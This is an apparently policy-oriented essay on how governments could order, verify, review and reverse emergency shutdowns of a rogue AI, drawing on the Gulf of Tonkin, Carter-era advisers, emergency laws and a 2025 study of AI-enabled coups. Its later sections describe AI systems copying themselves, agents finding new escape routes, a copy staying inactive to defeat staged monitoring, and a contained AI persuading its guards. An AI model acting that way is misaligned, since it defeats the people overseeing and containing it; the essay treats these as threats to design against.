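On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack and fired hundreds of rounds into the dark. Hanyok's 2001 study for the National Security Agency, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, concluded that the second attack never happened. North Vietnam's navy spent that night salvaging two boats damaged in the first battle.

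The commander at the scene, Captain John Herrick, reported doubts within an hour. Pilots overhead had seen no boats, and the sonar had picked up the noise of the destroyers' own propellers. President Johnson approved air strikes less than three hours after the supposed battle ended. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara then held back the final order while Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the commander in the Pacific, looked for confirmation.

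Sharp's evidence for the attack was an NSA translation of an intercepted message, in which the North Vietnamese appeared to report that they had "sacrificed two ships". An American listening station in the Philippines had translated the same phrase as "two comrades", which probably referred to casualties from 2 August. The NSA had also combined two separate messages. The North Vietnamese must have drafted the message at about the time the destroyers opened fire, so it could not have reported on the finished battle. The strikes still went ahead after Sharp told the Pentagon that the message "pins it down better than anything so far", according to a telephone transcript in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (Hanyok, 2006).

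Other intercepts suggested the opposite. A Marine listening post had warned that three boats were preparing to attack. Just as the destroyers opened fire, it reported that two torpedo boats, including one named in the warning, needed a tow to port. NSA analysts then suggested that boats from a different base had carried out the attack. Hanyok calculated that those boats would have had to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour, far beyond their top speed.

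The NSA then presented the evidence selectively. In one summary from 6 August, it claimed that the intercepts proved the attack "irrefutably". The summary quoted a message as saying that a squadron commander "had met the enemy", but the original message was an instruction about what to do if the boats met the enemy later. The agency's official chronology in October used six of the 59 relevant intelligence reports, and all six suggested that North Vietnam was planning or had made an attack.

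The NSA's director of policy, Louis Giles, disputed parts of this in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there had been no attack but denied that the agency had skewed or withheld anything. He argued that the chronology was an internal history and that Johnson knew the translation was uncertain. Johnson wrote in his memoirs that experts had told him "two comrades" could mean two boats or two men. Hanyok replies that the Vietnamese word for comrade cannot reasonably mean a boat. The experts therefore seem to have told Johnson about the doubt but explained it badly.

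Giles is right that a chronology from October could not have misled Johnson in August, although congressional investigators later relied on it. He is less convincing when he claims that eyewitness accounts decided the matter and the intercepts merely supported them. He attributes a statement to this effect to McNamara, but a friendly senator made it and McNamara only agreed. Sharp's phone call is better evidence of what settled the decision at the time.

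The analysts' motives are still in dispute. History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok* carries a press report in which two people familiar with Hanyok's study said that NSA officers had distorted the intelligence to cover up their mistakes. Hanyok leaves the motive open in the study. He finds no proof of political pressure and thinks the staff probably believed the attack had happened and explained away evidence that did not fit. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recalled orders to give only the facts, without comment on the quality of the evidence, because everyone knew that Johnson disliked uncertainty. Many officials who doubted that the attack had happened kept quiet.

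Congress gave Johnson broad authority to use force in Southeast Asia, with only two senators voting against. His officials had drafted a similar resolution in June, so they might have found another occasion to seek it. But on 18 September two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts, and this time the military searched the area before acting. It found no wreckage, and Johnson did not retaliate. The NSA kept Hanyok's findings secret until 2005. According to History News Network, senior officials feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence behind the Iraq war.

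### How one adviser can steer a group

Requiring several people to agree does not prevent this kind of manipulation. Maoz (1990) argues in *Framing the National Interest* that group members may switch their choice without changing what they want, because somebody has manipulated how the group decides.

Advisers can mislead leaders by controlling the order of votes. For example, three ministers might have to choose between pausing a model, closing its data centre and leaving it running.

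| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | Pause | Close | Leave running |
| Defence | Close | Leave running | Pause |
| Economy | Leave running | Pause | Close |

The defence minister ranks pausing last because he thinks it would only warn the AI. In two-way votes, pausing beats closing, closing beats leaving the model running, and leaving it running beats pausing, each by two votes to one. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner. An adviser who wants the model left running would have the ministers vote first between pausing and closing. Pausing would win, then lose to leaving the model running. If the first vote were between closing and leaving it running, the ministers would end up choosing to pause.

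The ministers could protect themselves by voting dishonestly when they saw what the adviser was doing, but in the experiments that Maoz cites, people did this only about 30 per cent of the time. A simpler defence is to vote on every pair of options, which would show that no option beats both of the others.

Small steps can also lead a group to a decision it has already rejected. In December 1981, Israel's defence minister, Ariel Sharon, presented the cabinet with a plan for a large invasion of Lebanon, which most ministers opposed. Supporters tried at least five more times to get some version of it approved. After a more limited invasion began in June 1982, Sharon let the army advance without the cabinet's permission. Maoz argues that these advances forced ministers to approve further measures against their better judgement. In an AI emergency, an official who wanted a national network shutdown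 could first ask to isolate one company's network, then argue that stopping there would leave the job unfinished.

Maoz thinks framing may work even better in governments than in laboratories, because ministers differ in how much they know about the subject. That is plausible for AI, which few ministers understand well, but it is a prediction rather than an experimental result. He also warns that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to establish what a manipulator intended.

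In a 1997 book chapter, Paul Hoyt and Jean Garrison studied how President Carter's advisers manipulated decisions. They distinguished between changing who takes part in a decision, controlling the procedure, and trying to sway individuals.

Carter's staff offer examples of the first two. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, sent him meeting summaries that the other participants had not checked, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance complained in his memoirs that these often failed to reflect the full range of views. In April 1980, while Vance was on holiday, Carter held a meeting at which he approved an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The plan's main opponent was therefore absent, whether or not anyone intended that. Vance objected when he returned, but Carter did not change his mind, and Vance resigned.

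Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) looks beyond individual advisers to the rules that govern what information reaches a leader. According to Columbia University's school of international affairs, Jost combined a new data set covering many countries with detailed histories of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. Jost's *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (2023) describes three kinds of system. In an integrated system, agencies can reach the leader and challenge one another's information. In a siloed system, each agency reports to the leader but can't see what the others say. In a fragmented system, agencies are shut out of the leader's decisions. Jost finds that leaders miscalculate less with integrated systems.

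Leaders choose these systems, so countries with integrated ones may also differ in other ways that help them avoid mistakes. Jost argues that leaders accept worse information because the institutions that inform them best also give officials more power to punish them. A leader who fears the bureaucracy therefore has a reason to keep it divided. A president who distrusted the government's AI experts might exclude them from the briefings where their advice was most needed.

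### Whether the remedies work

The political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy" in 1972. Under this system, advisers with different views argue in front of the leader, while a neutral manager makes sure each has enough information, staff and time to make a case. Jost's findings support the idea. So does a 1987 study by Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth, who rated American decision-making in 19 crises and found that better procedures usually went with better outcomes. Critics disputed some of their ratings, and the link may exist because easier crises leave more time for good procedure.

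Multiple advocacy would have helped in 1961 by letting Esterline and Hawkins tell Kennedy what they told Bissell. It helps less if every advocate relies on the same misleading briefing, and a leader with ten minutes has no time for a long debate.

Appointing somebody to argue against the majority is quicker. In a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that groups with an assigned critic generally did better than those that relied on an expert's plan alone. But when Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned critics with genuine dissenters in 2001, the groups with a genuine dissenter came up with more good solutions.

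Having a devil's advocate can also make dissent easier to ignore. Officials in the Johnson administration treated George Ball, who sincerely opposed escalation in Vietnam, as the in-house devil's advocate. James Thomson, a former White House aide, later wrote that this let them feel they had heard the other side before carrying on as planned. It would be better to find someone who really disagrees and give them five minutes with the leader.

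Stating probabilities as numbers has the strongest experimental support. In 1951, American analysts agreed that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When the CIA's Sherman Kent asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) analysed nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events and found that rounding them to broad verbal categories made them less accurate. In an earlier experiment, Friedman's team found that numbers made national security professionals less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information first.

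Numerical estimates matter even more for a shutdown, because the thresholds worked out earlier are numerical. An official cannot compare a "fair chance" that an AI has escaped with a threshold of 5 per cent. But a number can make a guess look more reliable than it is, and an adviser who wants a particular result can choose a number just above or below the threshold. Advisers should therefore give a range, explain its basis and say which event the probability refers to. "Eighty per cent" could mean the chance that an AI has left its test environment, the chance that it is dangerous or the chance that a shutdown would work.

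Direct access to raw reports has a mixed record. After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy set up the White House Situation Room, partly so that cables would reach his staff without going through the agencies first. In 1964, senior officials insisted on seeing the intercepts. According to NSA, one of its managers recalled that the officials wanted to do their own analysis and "weren't overly interested in what we thought". They misread the intercepts because they lacked the Vietnamese text and the skill to interpret it.

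A leader's staff would have the same trouble with an AI agent's logs. Raw evidence is most useful when an independent specialist reads it and looks for whatever does not fit. Sometimes no specialist is needed. In 1914, one message to the corps responsible for the area around Temes-Kubin was enough to expose the false report.

A written record mostly helps people find mistakes afterwards. The NSA historian Robert Hanyok could trace the agency's errors over the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 because it had kept most of its reports. But the Vietnamese text behind the key translation is missing, as is the 1914 telegram reporting a Serbian attack at Temes-Kubin. Advisers who know that someone will check their words may be more careful, though they may also hedge, as the Joint Chiefs did when they gave the Bay of Pigs plan a "fair chance" of success. Whoever writes the record also has power over what the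 leader hears. Cyrus Vance found that the summaries of meetings Zbigniew Brzezinski sent to President Carter sometimes differed from his own memory of what had been said.

Investigators who later have only the minutes may find little trace of some of these remedies. A long argument can shrink to a sentence saying that officials discussed the risks, and an assigned critic's objections look like part of the routine. Raw reports are lost unless somebody attaches them. A probability is the easiest to preserve, provided the minutes record who gave it and what it referred to. If Gray's 30 per cent had replaced "fair", Bundy would have found it harder to describe the Pentagon as enthusiastic, and Lemnitzer would not have needed to explain later what the Chiefs had meant. Dissenters can similarly protect their objections by writing them personally and attaching them to the minutes. Recording a probability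 or attaching an objection takes a few minutes at most in an emergency.

### Who would brief a leader on a rogue AI

Most people who could explain a rogue AI to a president or prime minister would gain or lose from the decision. The table lists their possible interests, which don't necessarily make their advice wrong.

| Adviser | Possible gain from a shutdown | Possible gain from delay |
|---|---|---|
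| The AI's developer | Limits its liability and looks responsible | Keeps its customers and may fix the fault before the public learns of it |
| A rival developer | Puts a competitor out of action | Avoids a precedent for shutting down its own models |
| Government AI testers | Vindicates their warnings and strengthens their case for more powers | Keeps developers' cooperation, or hides a mistake in their own tests |
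| Intelligence agencies | Denies foreign spies a powerful tool | Lets them watch the AI, or keep using the model |
| The armed forces | Protects their networks | Keeps military systems that depend on the model running |
| The economy or finance ministry | May prevent a much larger loss | Avoids an immediate fall in markets and output |
| Cloud and grid operators | Protects their equipment | Avoids lost business and lawsuits |
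| The leader's political staff | Makes the leader look decisive | Avoids blame for an unpopular false alarm |

The dispute over Fable 5 in June shows how hard it is to interpret these interests. Amazon's warning to the White House is more credible because Amazon stood to lose money on its investment in Anthropic if Fable failed. But Amazon also develops its own AI models, so officials could not have judged the evidence from Amazon's motives alone.

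Whoever chooses the participants in the call may have more influence than anyone on it. This would often be the national security adviser, whose own preference might be hard to detect. Governments could reduce this power by setting the list of advisers before an emergency and including at least one person who would lose from a shutdown and one who would lose from delay. Each adviser could disclose any financial or institutional interest and send the leader a probability estimate before hearing anyone else's.

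## Carrying out, refusing, reviewing and reversing an order

When an official orders a shutdown, somebody at a private company usually has to carry it out, perhaps an engineer at a developer, a technician in a data centre or a controller at a utility. That person will probably know less than the official about the reasons for the order, and may have only minutes to decide whether it is genuine and whether to obey it.

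### Verifying the order and proving compliance

Codes and call-backs can show who sent an order. Staff also need to check that the sender has the power to order that measure, because a real official can exceed their authority. AI agents can be bad at both checks. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. He argues that an agent should have no say in whether a stop order binds it, and that controls outside its reach should verify and enforce the order.

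A valid order may stop only part of a system. An agent consists of a model and a program that acts on the model's output, and the two often run on different companies' servers. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the program's host shuts down the server, the program can start again elsewhere. None of the AI laws and standards Perez surveyed provides for stopping a system at several of these points at once. An order therefore needs to name every company that must act, and one official should track which companies have confirmed that they have done so.

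Voluntary cooperation may not be enough. Antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain Conficker, a malicious program that began spreading between computers in November 2008. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Cutting the power at a site can destroy logs that investigators will need, so staff could first disconnect the machines from the network, then copy the logs, and then switch the machines off. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would make a company preserve its records "as soon as practicable" after an order, but it doesn't require this before the shutdown. If a model is copying itself and staff can't disconnect it, they should cut the power even if that destroys the logs.

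Proving that a system has stopped can be harder than stopping it. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from customers' pictures without proper consent. The company's proof was a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Perez notes that outsiders cannot easily confirm such a deletion, because a model's weights are quick to copy. Inspectors can more easily confirm that a data centre's machines have stopped, because its electricity use falls, but copies of the system may still exist elsewhere.

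### Liability for obeying a wrong order

If a data centre obeys a mistaken order and a hospital loses access to its records, the hospital and its patients might sue the data centre's owner. The AI Kill Switch Act does not protect owners from such lawsuits. The owner could argue in court that federal law left it no choice, but it would not know beforehand whether a judge would agree, so its lawyers might advise it to wait before obeying.

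Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which covers emergencies on the electricity grid, is better designed. It shields utilities from lawsuits over actions they take to comply with an emergency order, unless they are grossly negligent, and gives them a way to recover the costs.

Utilities have good reason to want this protection. In 2005, the energy secretary used a different section of the Act to order a power station near Washington to keep running, because the capital's supply depended on it. Virginia later fined the owner for breaching air pollution limits while obeying the order. Congress changed the law in 2015 so that obeying such an order no longer counts as breaking environmental rules.

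Protection can also be too generous, because a company that expects Congress to protect it from lawsuits has little reason to question an order. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several phone companies helped the National Security Agency monitor communications without warrants, and customers sued them. In 2008, Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity, provided that the government had assured them in writing that the programme was lawful. Judges then dismissed the cases without deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

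A sensible rule would protect any company that verified an order and carried it out with reasonable care, even if the official was wrong to give it. The government would compensate a hospital harmed by the order, which would give officials a reason to keep their orders narrow. The same protection should cover a technician who unplugs a machine under the order. Perez cites the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they don't really control.

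### Whether staff may refuse

A company that refuses an order under the AI Kill Switch Act could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider any good-faith efforts to comply, but the bill does not let a company refuse because it thinks the order is wrong. South Korea's law does allow refusal for a justifiable reason.

People who can refuse an order are a check on bad ones. The phone company Qwest declined to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records without a court's approval, although larger competitors cooperated. In 2016, Apple refused to write software that would help the FBI break into a dead attacker's iPhone, even after a judge ordered it to. Apple argued that the law gave the government no such power, and the FBI dropped the case six weeks later after finding another way in. The staff told to carry out an order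 may also know something that the official who gave it doesn't, such as which machines a hospital depends on.

An engineer's refusal to shut down a rogue AI could do much more harm than an officer's refusal of an illegal launch order, because the AI would keep running. Even a ten-minute argument could give it time to copy itself to other machines. Officials also could not easily tell whether a company was refusing on principle or to protect its revenue. If several companies have to act, one refusal may let the AI escape.

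Staff should have more freedom to refuse an order when its effects are harder to reverse. If a measure is easy to reverse, they should carry out any order they can verify and object afterwards. The bill's appeal timetable is based on this approach. Exceptions should be narrow, such as when obeying would immediately endanger someone's life. No appeal can undo the deaths that blacking out a region may cause, so the utility's duty manager could have the right to hold such an order for ten minutes while a second official confirms it. If the second official doesn't confirm it in that time, the order should lapse.

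Employees who think their company is wrong to obey or refuse an order also need somewhere to report it. California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These laws would probably protect an engineer who reported that managers were ignoring a stop order, but it is less clear that they would protect one who reported that the order was politically motivated.

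### Checks that do not delay an order

Some safeguards add almost no delay to an emergency order. An official can write down the reason while staff verify the order, and the other steps can wait until the machines have stopped. Perez proposes that every emergency order state its reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary, and specify the conditions for resuming.

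Written reasons can give a court grounds to block an emergency order, but officials may then issue a similar one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban within a month because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The department then withdrew the order and issued another to the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, since the judge had blocked only the first order. Rigs left the Gulf in the meantime, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A law on AI shutdowns should therefore require new evidence before officials can replace an order that a court has blocked.

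Expiry dates often fail because renewal is too easy. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop emergencies from continuing indefinitely. Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a brief written notice. President Carter declared an emergency in November 1979 over the hostage crisis in Iran, and every president since has renewed it.

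Something similar happened after the Indian government cut off the internet in Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019, when it revoked the region's autonomy. In January 2020, India's Supreme Court ruled that the government could not suspend the service indefinitely and had to publish its orders. Officials kept renewing restrictions anyway, and high-speed mobile internet did not return until February 2021. This is another reason to have someone other than the original decision-maker approve any extension.

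Telling the legislature about an order is a weak check if it cannot or will not act. The National Emergencies Act requires both houses of Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, and for decades they mostly ignored this duty. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement, but it had to change the law after a 1983 Supreme Court ruling on similar powers, and the president can now veto a resolution to end one. In 2019, both houses voted twice to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is stronger because emergency regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them. Congress could apply the same rule to any AI shutdown that lasted more than a few days.

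Courts are independent of the official who gave the order, but they tend to defer to the government on security and may not see the evidence. In 1944, in a case brought by Fred Korematsu, the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. About forty years later, a judge overturned Korematsu's conviction because the government had withheld intelligence that contradicted its claims. In 1953, the Supreme Court let the air force withhold its report on a fatal bomber crash from the victims' widows, and the justices did not read the report before ruling. The families later obtained the report and said it described poor maintenance and contained no military secrets.

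Judges reviewing an AI shutdown would need access to the classified evidence and an independent specialist to explain it. Public scrutiny would be limited because, under the AI Kill Switch Act, freedom of information laws don't cover the non-public information that companies submit. The exemption makes sense for details of an unfixed security flaw, but it has no time limit, so it would still apply after the company had fixed the flaw.

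Canada's Emergencies Act combines several of these checks. The government invoked it on 14 February 2022 against protests that had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. Banks froze more than 200 accounts without court orders, and the emergency rules protected them from lawsuits if they acted in good faith. The government ended the emergency on 23 February. The Act requires a public inquiry afterwards, and the judge who led it reluctantly concluded that the government had met the legal threshold. In January 2024, a Federal Court judge ruled that it had not. Both reviews were thorough but came too late to help anyone whose account was frozen.

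### Orders against disfavoured companies and speech

A government could also use a power to stop dangerous AI to punish a company it dislikes. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees the June 2026 order against Anthropic as an example. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms restricting their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation no American company had received before. The June order then restricted Anthropic's models but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on which the same technique worked. The R Street Institute warns that any later administration could use export controls the same way against a company it found inconvenient.

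This is circumstantial evidence of a political motive. Officials said no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and they asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, which suggests that Anthropic was not their only concern. But the law did not require them to explain why they had treated similar models differently. An AI shutdown law could require an official to record which other systems pose the same danger and why the order leaves them running. The record would also help if a competitor had made the complaint. The official could complete it within a day or two after the order, so it would not delay the shutdown.

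Loose definitions make it easier to use a shutdown order to suppress speech. Perez describes how in 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up South African politics in unrelated answers, and how this persisted despite xAI's first attempts to correct it. If the AI Kill Switch Act had been in force and xAI had met the Act's revenue test, the Secretary could arguably have called this a loss of control and shut Grok down over what it said. A Secretary who disliked a chatbot's answers about an election could try the same argument.

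American courts have sometimes protected speech quickly. In September 2020, a judge blocked the Trump administration's ban on the Chinese messaging app WeChat hours before it was due to start, because the ban probably violated users' right to free speech. But in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, giving weight to the government's fears about China collecting users' data. A shutdown law could avoid much of the uncertainty about how courts would rule by forbidding orders based on the opinions an AI expresses and requiring officials to point to something it has done, such as breaking into a computer.

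### Emergency control of AI as a step towards seizing power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study for the research group Forethought, describes a graver kind of misuse. In one of its scenarios, a head of state cites national security to bring all frontier AI development under a new agency, and gains exclusive access to the most capable systems. He uses them to win elections and watch his opponents. He then stages a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

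The study assumes AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and it does not estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup. Its scenarios can help find weak points in a law, but they are not evidence that a coup is likely.

A shutdown power would be one of those weak points. A leader would not need a central agency if he could order every developer to stop except one he controlled. He could stage a rogue AI incident to justify the order, and the longer the order lasted, the further ahead his own systems would get.

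Leaders still depend on people who can refuse or report an illegitimate order, and Davidson and colleagues warn that loyal AI systems could replace those people. If software at every data centre carried out shutdown orders automatically, no technician would be there to question an order that spared only one company's machines. This is a good reason to keep people involved in the largest shutdowns, even though people act more slowly than software.

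Having no shutdown power would be dangerous too. Davidson and colleagues also worry about company executives secretly making AI systems loyal to themselves, and a government without shutdown power would have no defence against those systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing authority and sharing access to advanced AI among several independent bodies. They admit that a determined leader might remove many of these protections, but think some potential plotters would act only if they found an easy opportunity.

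This suggests two limits for a shutdown law. A single official could stop one developer's system, but an order covering most of the industry should lapse within a day unless people outside the executive branch approve it. And no shutdown order should let the government take a model's weights or use the model.

### Whether checks teach officials to hesitate

An official who expects a lawsuit, a hearing and an inquiry may wait for evidence that comes too late. Regulators can be slow even when their powers are well established. After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded it two days after China did, the last of the world's main regulators to act. No other 737 MAX crashed in those two days, but a rogue AI could spread a long way in that time.

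Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be readier to order a severe shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. The same probably applies to harm to their careers. Let *a* be the blame an official expects for ordering a needless shutdown and *b* the blame for missing a real emergency. An official who cared only about blame would order a shutdown when the chance of a real emergency was above

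*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If officials are blamed equally for a needless order and a missed emergency, their threshold for acting is 50 per cent. In the earlier example of pausing a test, the public would want a threshold of 1 per cent. Reviews that look only at shutdowns widen this gap, because they find needless orders but not the emergencies officials missed.

Inquiries should therefore also examine serious warnings on which nobody acted, and judge officials on what they knew at the time. They should accept that some reasonable decisions will turn out to be false alarms. Officials will still hesitate somewhat. This matters least when the order is for a regional blackout, because a mistake would kill people, and most when the order is to pause a model. A written reason and an expiry date are probably enough for a short pause, with a full inquiry only if it becomes an extended shutdown.

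### Restarting

Most AI laws do not specify how a system may return to service, and Anthropic had to negotiate the staged restoration of Fable 5 with the government that had restricted it. Perez offers the 737 MAX as a better model. The FAA set no date for the aircraft's return, but required Boeing to change the software, pilots to complete new training, and each plane to receive specified repairs before it flew again. The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, after 20 months. It needed proof that the danger was gone, but did not need the accident investigation to be finished.

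Unlike a grounded plane, a rogue AI might try to escape its containment. Gruetzemacher's main warning about recovery is that lifting containment before removing the threat would bring back the original danger. If the AI's files are still on the machines, it will probably start running again when they do, even if it never hid a copy of itself. An AI that is contained but still running could also try to persuade its guards that it is safe.

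Closing the route by which an AI escaped is weak evidence that it cannot escape again. In July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, but its agents soon found another. Investigators should also account for every known copy of the AI and replace every password and key it could have read, then test the rebuilt system while it is disconnected.

The developer should prepare this evidence, but an independent team should check it because the developer has a conflict of interest. A named official should then have to decide within a fixed time whether to approve the restart, and give reasons for a refusal. Otherwise a government could keep a company it dislikes closed by not replying.

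The systems also have to return in a safe order. Gruetzemacher notes that if responders cut the power but left the networks connected, they might need to disconnect the networks before restoring the power. Otherwise the AI's machines would come back on already connected to one another. He also suggests that restarting large power systems after an emergency shutdown should require two people to authenticate themselves physically, so that neither an AI nor one insider could do it alone. After a large shutdown, a reasonable sequence would be:

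1. Disconnect suspect data centres from their networks and from any backup power.
2. Restore electricity to hospitals, water systems and homes.
3. Restore emergency communications on equipment that responders have checked or replaced.
4. Restart data centres in a diagnostic mode, still disconnected.
5. Reconnect networks one section at a time.
6. Restart the suspect model last, if at all.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a copy of the AI has survived, and that responders reconnect one section and watch it for two days. If they would notice a surviving copy four times out of five, seeing nothing cuts the chance that one exists to about 1 per cent:

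(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) = 1 per cent.

But a copy that knew about the test could stay inactive until everything was back online, so two days without activity would give responders almost no evidence that the equipment was clean. Staged reconnection is still worthwhile because it limits how far a copy could spread if it acted sooner. Replacing the equipment is safer than monitoring it if a copy might wait, but far more expensive.

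Gruetzemacher adds that a recovery would be inadequate if it restored the infrastructure but concentrated power. A government that takes over a cloud company's machines to search them should have to return them by a fixed date, even if it has found other uses for the computing power.
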